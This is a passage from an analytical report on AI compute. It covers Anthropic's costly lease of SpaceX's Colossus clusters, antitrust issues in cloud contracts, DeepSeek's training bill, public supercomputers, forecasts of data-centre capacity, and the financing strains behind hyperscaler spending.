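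Anthropic may have paid a high price for the speed. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the fee is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the top of Denain and Wu's range of rental prices, $15 billion would rent about 570,000 H100-equivalents for a year, twice the capacity of Colossus 1. Anthropic therefore paid more than $3 an hour unless SpaceX provided about as much capacity at Colossus 2 as at Colossus 1.

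Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than long-term capacity and which the company buys when demand exceeds that capacity. Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

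Anthropic also accepted the risk of losing the machines. In May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company had asked for the short lease term and might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The two companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, a rate Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. If either company gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic would lose the capacity between April and June 2027.

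That would be a large loss, since a full year at the higher rate comes to about $37 billion. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, so SpaceX would receive roughly 45% of the two combined. Much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's is due later, and some of it depends on lenders. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that one side can end or that require a supplier to secure financing, buildings or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027.

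This is close to the textbook case of a supplier that could raise its price after a customer succeeds. The monthly fee has more than doubled, but Anthropic is getting more capacity, so the increase doesn't show that SpaceX has used its position to charge more. A higher price for the same chips in 2027 would be better evidence.

SpaceX would also lose heavily if the deal ended. It makes more than half its money from renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image generator. In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected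 the opposite, and Infobae reported no notice of cancellation.

Economic theory predicts that an owner will rent compute to a rival when the rent exceeds what its own laboratory would gain by refusing. SpaceX fits that prediction. But the result is less encouraging for the variety of research than for access. Anthropic gained compute it badly needed, while one of the few other developers with a giant cluster cut back some of its own work.

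OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to rely less on rivals. OpenAI has developed a chip with Broadcom for running finished models, and Anthropic is designing its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centres from partners that find the land and power. A company created to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic borrowed $35 billion to do so, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom and the lenders have no competing model to favour, but Anthropic warned that suppliers who lose their financing might deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing.

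### The terms at issue in competition inquiries

Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on AI partnerships in January 2025, and the UK competition authority issued a decision on cloud services that July. Such inquiries centre on spending commitments, switching charges and software licences, all of which affect large and small customers differently.

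Charges for moving data out of a cloud matter little to the largest developers. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes would cost $500,000. Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX that much every seven minutes, but it is half the yearly computing budget of a start-up that spends $1 million. Rewriting software for another type of chip can also make switching expensive. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, which makes its threat to leave any one of them more credible.

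Software licensing can affect competition between clouds when a cloud company also sells software that businesses need. Suppose a customer spends $2 million on rented machines and $1 million on a database licence, and the seller charges 50% more for the licence when the database runs on a rival's cloud. The rival would have to cut its machine prices by a quarter to match the seller's total. AI training uses little such software, so a remedy for unfair licences would help ordinary business customers more than AI developers. It could still spread cloud revenue among more providers, and that revenue pays for a good part of their investment in AI.

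Spending commitments are harder to judge because they also help to pay for construction. Banning them would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, but could slow the building of new data centres, because a builder with a guaranteed tenant can borrow against the contract. Exclusive resale rights are less necessary. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI's products while OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services remained in place. This suggests a developer can promise a supplier enough business to justify new buildings and still sell its models through any cloud provider.

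### DeepSeek's training bill

Chinese developers have had to work with less hardware. The most famous result is DeepSeek-V3, whose training run cost $5.6 million and was equivalent to running 2,000 chips for 58 days. If each chip ran at a quarter of an H100's peak speed, the run would have taken about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used in the largest current training runs.

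DeepSeek's headline cost excludes most of what a competitor would have to pay for. Buying 2,000 chips of that class at about $30,000 each would cost $60 million, before servers, buildings and staff. If final runs accounted for the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, its total computing bill, including experiments, would be $25–46 million. OpenAI spent 110 to 200 times that estimate on research and development compute in 2024.

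If each DeepSeek chip counts as one H100, OpenAI's whole stock of chips at the end of 2024 could have matched DeepSeek's chip-hours in a little over seven hours. DeepSeek therefore shows that a developer can produce a leading model with a small fraction of the largest companies' compute. It used efficient designs such as mixture of experts. It also built on methods that others had published, so its spending is a poor estimate of what those methods cost to develop.

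Most researchers could not afford $5.6 million either. It is 56 times the $100,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues used as an example of an academic budget.

### Public computing

Governments can provide compute to researchers who couldn't otherwise afford it, either by building machines or by allocating time on existing ones, as the US National AI Research Resource does. The public share of capacity is small. El Capitan, the largest known public system in early 2025, was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, judging by its performance relative to Colossus. That was about 0.6% of the AI compute that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2024, and about 0.2% of the total sold by the end of 2025. El Capitan also belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory, so most academics can't use it.

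The value of 44,000 H100-equivalents to open research depends on how a programme divides them. At a quarter of peak speed, the whole machine would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three and a half months, enough for one training run on the scale of today's largest. If the programme split the machine among a thousand research groups, each would get the equivalent of 44 chips, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year. That is more than seven times what $100,000 rents, and far more than most of the methods Gundlach and colleagues studied need to show their value. The thousand groups could try far more ideas than a single project could, but none could check whether a method still works at the scale of the largest training runs.

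A government could afford such a machine. At $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the price of Nvidia's B300, the chips would cost about $750 million. Anthropic will pay SpaceX that much in about a week. Keeping a constant share of the world's compute is much harder, because a public machine that stayed the same size in 2025 lost two-thirds of its share.

Unmet demand for public machines, as on Canada's national platform, is a poor measure of their benefit, because researchers who are refused time may rent chips, borrow a colleague's or choose another topic. A programme that scores applications could measure the benefit better by comparing groups that narrowly won time with groups that narrowly missed it. These groups would be of similar quality, so later differences in their papers and topics would mostly be due to the compute.

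### Cases that leave no record

Microsoft's resale rights show that an owner can keep a developer from reaching customers, and SpaceX's rentals show that an owner can choose to rent computing capacity to a rival rather than use it for its own research. It is harder to say how often either happens, because the evidence comes from companies large enough to publish a prospectus or attract reporters. These are also the customers that suppliers have most reason to keep. A start-up that gave up its project because it couldn't get chips in the shortage of early 2026 would have left no public filing.

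Case reports can't establish the net effect on progress either. The chips SpaceX rented out helped Anthropic but may have slowed work on SpaceX's own models, and nobody has measured the difference. Records of the requests cloud companies turned down, and of the prices they charged customers with and without competing models, would be better evidence of ordinary practice than another large contract.

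## Forecasts of capacity and concentration

Forecasters of computing capacity extend past trends, add up announced projects, or estimate which input (power, chips, memory or money) will run short first. Most of the hardware forecasts from 2024 and early 2025 that can already be checked were accurate or too low. Forecasting who will have the hardware is harder, because a group's share can't keep growing by a constant factor each year without eventually exceeding 100%.

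### Three ways to forecast capacity

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. Pilz and colleagues assumed that the leading AI supercomputers would keep growing at the rates measured since 2019. The leading machine of June 2030 would then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Small errors in a growth rate compound. The 90% confidence interval for growth in performance is 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, which amounts to between a 99-fold and a 184-fold increase over the five and a quarter years from March 2025. Extending the trend also doesn't establish whether anyone can supply the 9 gigawatts.

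Announced projects have locations and planned sizes, but developers announce far more than they build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts 377 proposals since 2021 for data centres of more than 100 megawatts. Together they would need about 306 gigawatts, 59% of which was proposed in 2025. Of the proposals from 2021 to 2024, 12% had a first phase running and another 37% were still progressing. The rest were uncertain, delayed, stalled or cancelled.

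Uptime Institute expects half of all proposed sites to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, so it counts 25% of the total proposed power, or about 77 gigawatts. This estimate may be too low, because it excludes sites that are built but fall short of their planned power. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the estimate would rise to about 115 gigawatts.

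The third method compares the inputs that growth requires with the likely supply of each. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, examines whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, which would take them to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030. That is 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double that efficiency, and training runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would divide the power needed for a given amount of compute by 24, so a run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

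| Possible limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word-pieces | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
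| Delays as data moves through the machine | Not applicable | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The study concluded that power would probably run short first, followed by chips, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. It also left open whether investors would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a detailed forecast of computing capacity. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock to reach 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The table compares this forecast and the two above with the latest estimates. Where a forecast has no figure for a date in the table, the figure shown is calculated from that forecast's growth rate.

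| Forecast | Forecast value | Latest estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues: compute of the leading machine, November 2026 | 730,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | Ahead |
| Power of the leading machine, November 2026 | 800 megawatts | 1,037 megawatts | Ahead |
| Dean: world stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million | Slightly ahead |
| Power needed by all AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts | Far ahead |
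| OpenAI's share of compute, end of 2025 | 8% | 9% | On pace |
| Compute added by xAI in 2025 | 1.3 million H100-equivalents | 0.4 million | Behind |
| Epoch AI: US power capacity for AI, end of 2025 | 6.5 gigawatts | About 20 gigawatts | Far ahead |
| Largest training run, end of 2026 | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | About 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Probably behind |
| All forecasts for 2030 | | | Not yet testable |

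The forecasts were least accurate on power. In 2024 Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. By the end of 2025, chips already sold worldwide needed about that much, and roughly 70% of the compute was in the United States. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, but even with a fifth fewer, the US figure would be more than twice the level expected by then. Dean's forecast was close on compute but assumed that each H100-equivalent would need half the power implied by Epoch AI's later estimate.

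The table uses Colossus 2 for compute and New Carlisle for power. New Carlisle has already reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 gigawatts for 2030. Cost seems to be near the trend of Pilz and colleagues, which gives $18 billion for a whole machine. Colossus 2's chips alone would have cost about $16 billion if they were all B200s.

There is enough hardware to close the apparent shortfall in training runs. At a quarter of its 16-bit peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform more than 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about three times what the trend requires. The estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is rough, because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and the newest models may have used more. If the shortfall is real, developers have chosen to use their compute for other things, such as experiments and serving users.

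AI Futures Project assessed its own forecast, *AI 2027*, early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) similarly found that compute had grown mostly on pace, except perhaps in the largest training run. Progress across all its measures, which include revenue and benchmark scores, was running at about 65% of the predicted rate, so a forecast can be right about hardware and still be wrong about what the hardware will achieve.

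Dean's forecasts for individual owners have a mixed record. Dean predicted that Google's share would fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% by the end of 2027, but it was about 25% at the end of 2025. Google added about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of its own TPUs that year, more than the 2.2 million Dean expected it to add from all its purchases.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2031

| Quantity | Latest figure | Forecast | Forecaster and date |
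|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 | 950 in 2030 | IEA, 2026 |
| Hyperscale operators' share of all data centre capacity | 48% | 67% by 2031 | Synergy, April 2026 |
| Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | $957 billion in 2026 | More than $1.5 trillion in 2027 | TrendForce, October 2026 |
| Power of the largest AI site | 1,037 megawatts | 2,263 megawatts in 2028 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
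| Compute of the largest AI site | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 3.7 million in January 2028 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |

The IEA expects electricity consumption to triple at AI-focused data centres by 2030 and to double at data centres overall. Its overall projection has barely changed since 2025, and growth that year matched it. The projection also roughly fits Uptime Institute's discounted count of 77 gigawatts of projects, though not every project proposed by 2025 will be finished by 2030. Running at 50–80% of capacity, those projects would use about 340 to 540 terawatt-hours a year, and the IEA projects an increase of 465.

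Synergy expects hyperscale operators to hold 67% of data centre capacity by 2031, Broadband Breakfast reports. The share in companies' own data centres would fall from 32% to 19%, and colocation providers' share from 20% to 14%. For hyperscale operators to reach 67% in five years, their capacity would have to grow about 17% a year faster than everyone else's. Yet colocation companies accounted for 80% of the power in the giant projects proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Institute. This is compatible with Synergy's forecast because hyperscalers rent many colocation buildings, and Synergy counts that rented capacity as theirs.

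Spending forecasts have repeatedly been too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast that the five hyperscalers would spend a little over $600 billion in 2026. Over the first half of that year, analysts raised their average forecast from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to Reuters figures quoted by The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now shows $777 billion, well above the initial forecasts of $600 billion and $485 billion, although these sources may count different kinds of spending.

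In Vanguard's chart, analysts' average forecast of spending is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Given the record so far, that plateau may reflect how little analysts know about later years more than any expectation that growth will stop. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is higher, partly because it includes four Chinese companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce had raised its estimate of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

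Sites under construction give firmer evidence of capacity up to about 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only if construction has started and it has a significant chance of completion. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin tops the list for 2028, followed by New Carlisle (1,925 megawatts), OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632). Uptime Institute lists Hyperion at 7,000 megawatts, the size Meta announced, so a total based on announcements would include more than four times the capacity Epoch AI expects there by 2028.

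Growth at the largest sites will probably be uneven. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth would return to its earlier trend as the Hyperion site and sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open. A pause in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of a lasting slowdown. The planned sites are close to the trend found by Pilz and colleagues, which implies that the largest site will have 3 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in June 2028. To reach 9 gigawatts by 2030, the largest site would then have to quadruple its power in two years.

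### When two developers outgrow everyone else

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI illustrated how quickly the use of compute could become concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. After *n* years their share is

20% × (4/3)<sup>*n*</sup>

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. The table starts from a world total of 100 units and works out what this leaves for everyone else.

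| Year | World total | Two developers | Everyone else | Growth of everyone else | Two developers' share of the total | Their share of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 2.75 times | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 2.64 times | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 2.45 times | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 2.10 times | 63% | 71% |
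| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 1.28 times | 84% | 95% |

In the first year the effect on the rest of the world is small, since its compute still grows 2.75-fold. By the fifth year its compute grows only 28%, and the two developers take 95% of all new compute. The pattern cannot continue into the sixth year, when the two developers would need 81,920 units and the world total would be only 72,900.

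If *s* is the two developers' share of compute at the start of a year, everyone else's compute grows by a factor of (3 − 4*s*)/(1 − *s*) that year. Once *s* passes two-thirds, that factor is below 1, so other users would have to give up compute they already have. Google and Meta own a large part of the supply and need chips for search, advertising and their own models, so they would probably keep their chips or outbid the two developers long before that point. The trend is a reasonable guide to the next year or two, but not to the fifth year.

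The result also depends on the starting share and the growth rates. Epoch AI's later estimates put the two developers at about 15% of all compute sold by the end of 2025. From there, their share would reach 63% after five years instead of 84%. If they start at 20% but grow only 3.5-fold a year, they reach 43%. Their share rises faster if the world total grows more slowly. At the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports for the latest year, two developers who started at 20% and kept quadrupling would need the entire supply in less than four years.

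Recent evidence supports fast growth in the near term. The two developers' combined compute grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than assumed in the illustration. OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years. Its compute would still grow more than threefold a year because chips would be more efficient.

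Once the two developers can no longer gain share, their computing capacity can keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's does. Even if chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029, about 9% of current world output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

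### Power, memory and wafers

Dean expected limited supplies of advanced packaging and memory to hold growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year until 2027. After that, the supply of wafers would slow it to about 1.25-fold. With chips also improving 1.35-fold a year, the compute added each year would then grow only about 1.7-fold. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

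Slow grid connections are a problem everywhere, but developers can generate their own electricity. The IEA estimates that gas plants at data centres could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of such US projects had begun clearing land or building, and gas turbines are in short supply after orders rose 70% in 2025. A site that relies on gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. A single 9-gigawatt site run this way would need about 12 to 15 gigawatts of generators, so the 2030 projection of Pilz and colleagues looks difficult to meet at one location.

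Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. Companies may avoid it by training across several sites, and the largest single site would then understate the computing power its owner can use for training. Local opposition also encourages companies to build more, smaller sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) reports growing resistance from communities and legislators, though developers still proposed 84 giant data centres in the first half of 2026.

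### Spending more than comes in

Hyperscalers long paid for data centres from operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before investment. From 2023 to early 2026, the five companies' capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, capital expenditure will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If each were $100 billion at that point, spending would exceed cash flow by $47 billion one year later and by $138 billion two years later.

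On the same trends, Oracle had already passed this point by mid-2026 and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year, and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%. All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years.

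Hyperscalers need outside money to cover the gap between their spending and the cash they generate, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, share sales and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that four hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate. The gap could be larger, since Vanguard's consensus spending figures for 2027 and 2028 alone add up to $2.3 trillion.

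Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier developers. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centres for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. They valued a strong guarantor, charging 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom partly guaranteed and 8.5% on a smaller loan without that support, though part of the difference reflects the smaller loan's lower priority for repayment. On $24 billion, the difference amounts to $660 million a year.

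The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It bases this partly on Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion, and discussed the problem with executives from three neoclouds. Both accounts can be right, because a developer whose suppliers guarantee its loans can borrow, while a neocloud without such backing may not be able to.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 tested this argument. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters linked the November sell-off to worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. After a 25% fall, a company must sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. Oracle and CoreWeave depend on outside money far more than Microsoft does. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 before the November sell-off. Signed contracts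 will probably support much of that year's spending, so tighter finance would have a clearer effect on spending in 2028.

### What could change the shares

Expensive credit would probably concentrate ownership of computing capacity, since the richest companies could keep building while neoclouds stopped. It might also slow OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside capital to grow, and so reduce the concentration of use. A continuing memory shortage would favour buyers with large, early orders, among both owners and users of capacity.

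If demand for AI fell short of the capacity under construction, owners of idle chips would have to rent them cheaply to anyone, including universities and start-ups. Lenders who repossessed chips after a default would also need to find new users. Access would become easier, but ownership could still become more concentrated if the largest companies bought those that failed.

Ownership would become less concentrated if the leading developers bought their own hardware. Dean expected one of these developers to own about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Sales of Google's TPUs to other companies also spread ownership. In both cases, the same few developers could still use most of the chips.

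New projects are becoming somewhat more dispersed geographically, though half a year of announcements is weak evidence. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Pilz and colleagues expected the US lead to last at least six years from 2025, because the United States controls important parts of the chip supply chain. China's sites remain far smaller than those in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

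### If compute grows more slowly

Vanguard's plateau in spending can serve as a slowdown scenario. The calculation below assumes that chips take a constant share of spending, computing per dollar improves 30% a year, and owners retire no hardware.

| Year | Capital expenditure | H100-equivalents added | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 13 million | 20 million | |
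| 2026 | $777 billion | 32 million | 52 million | 2.6 times |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 58 million | 110 million | 2.1 times |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 82 million | 190 million | 1.8 times |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 98 million | 290 million | 1.5 times |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 139 million | 430 million | 1.5 times |

Even with flat spending, the stock grows about 21-fold in five years. If it tripled every year instead, it would grow 243-fold and pass 430 million in late 2028. A milestone that depended only on total compute would therefore arrive about two years later with flat spending. You likewise argues that a slowdown would not stop AI progress, because chips would keep improving and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

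The leading developers could postpone the effect of slower growth in compute by taking a larger share of the world total. Doubling their share would give them as much extra compute as they would gain in seven or eight months with a constant share of a total that triples each year. Slower growth would thus strengthen the pressure towards concentration, at least until those developers ran out of money or willing suppliers.

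Forecasts of AI capabilities depend on compute to different degrees. AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario would move from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers delayed those dates by roughly a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, the calculation rests on a model of AI progress in which most of the uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve.

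A delay could be longer if better methods also require more compute to find and use, as some of the training experiments suggest. It could be shorter if AI systems take over much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the continuation of all the main trends until 2030 as feasible, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a break in those trends. It also lists automated research, which could push growth above the trend.
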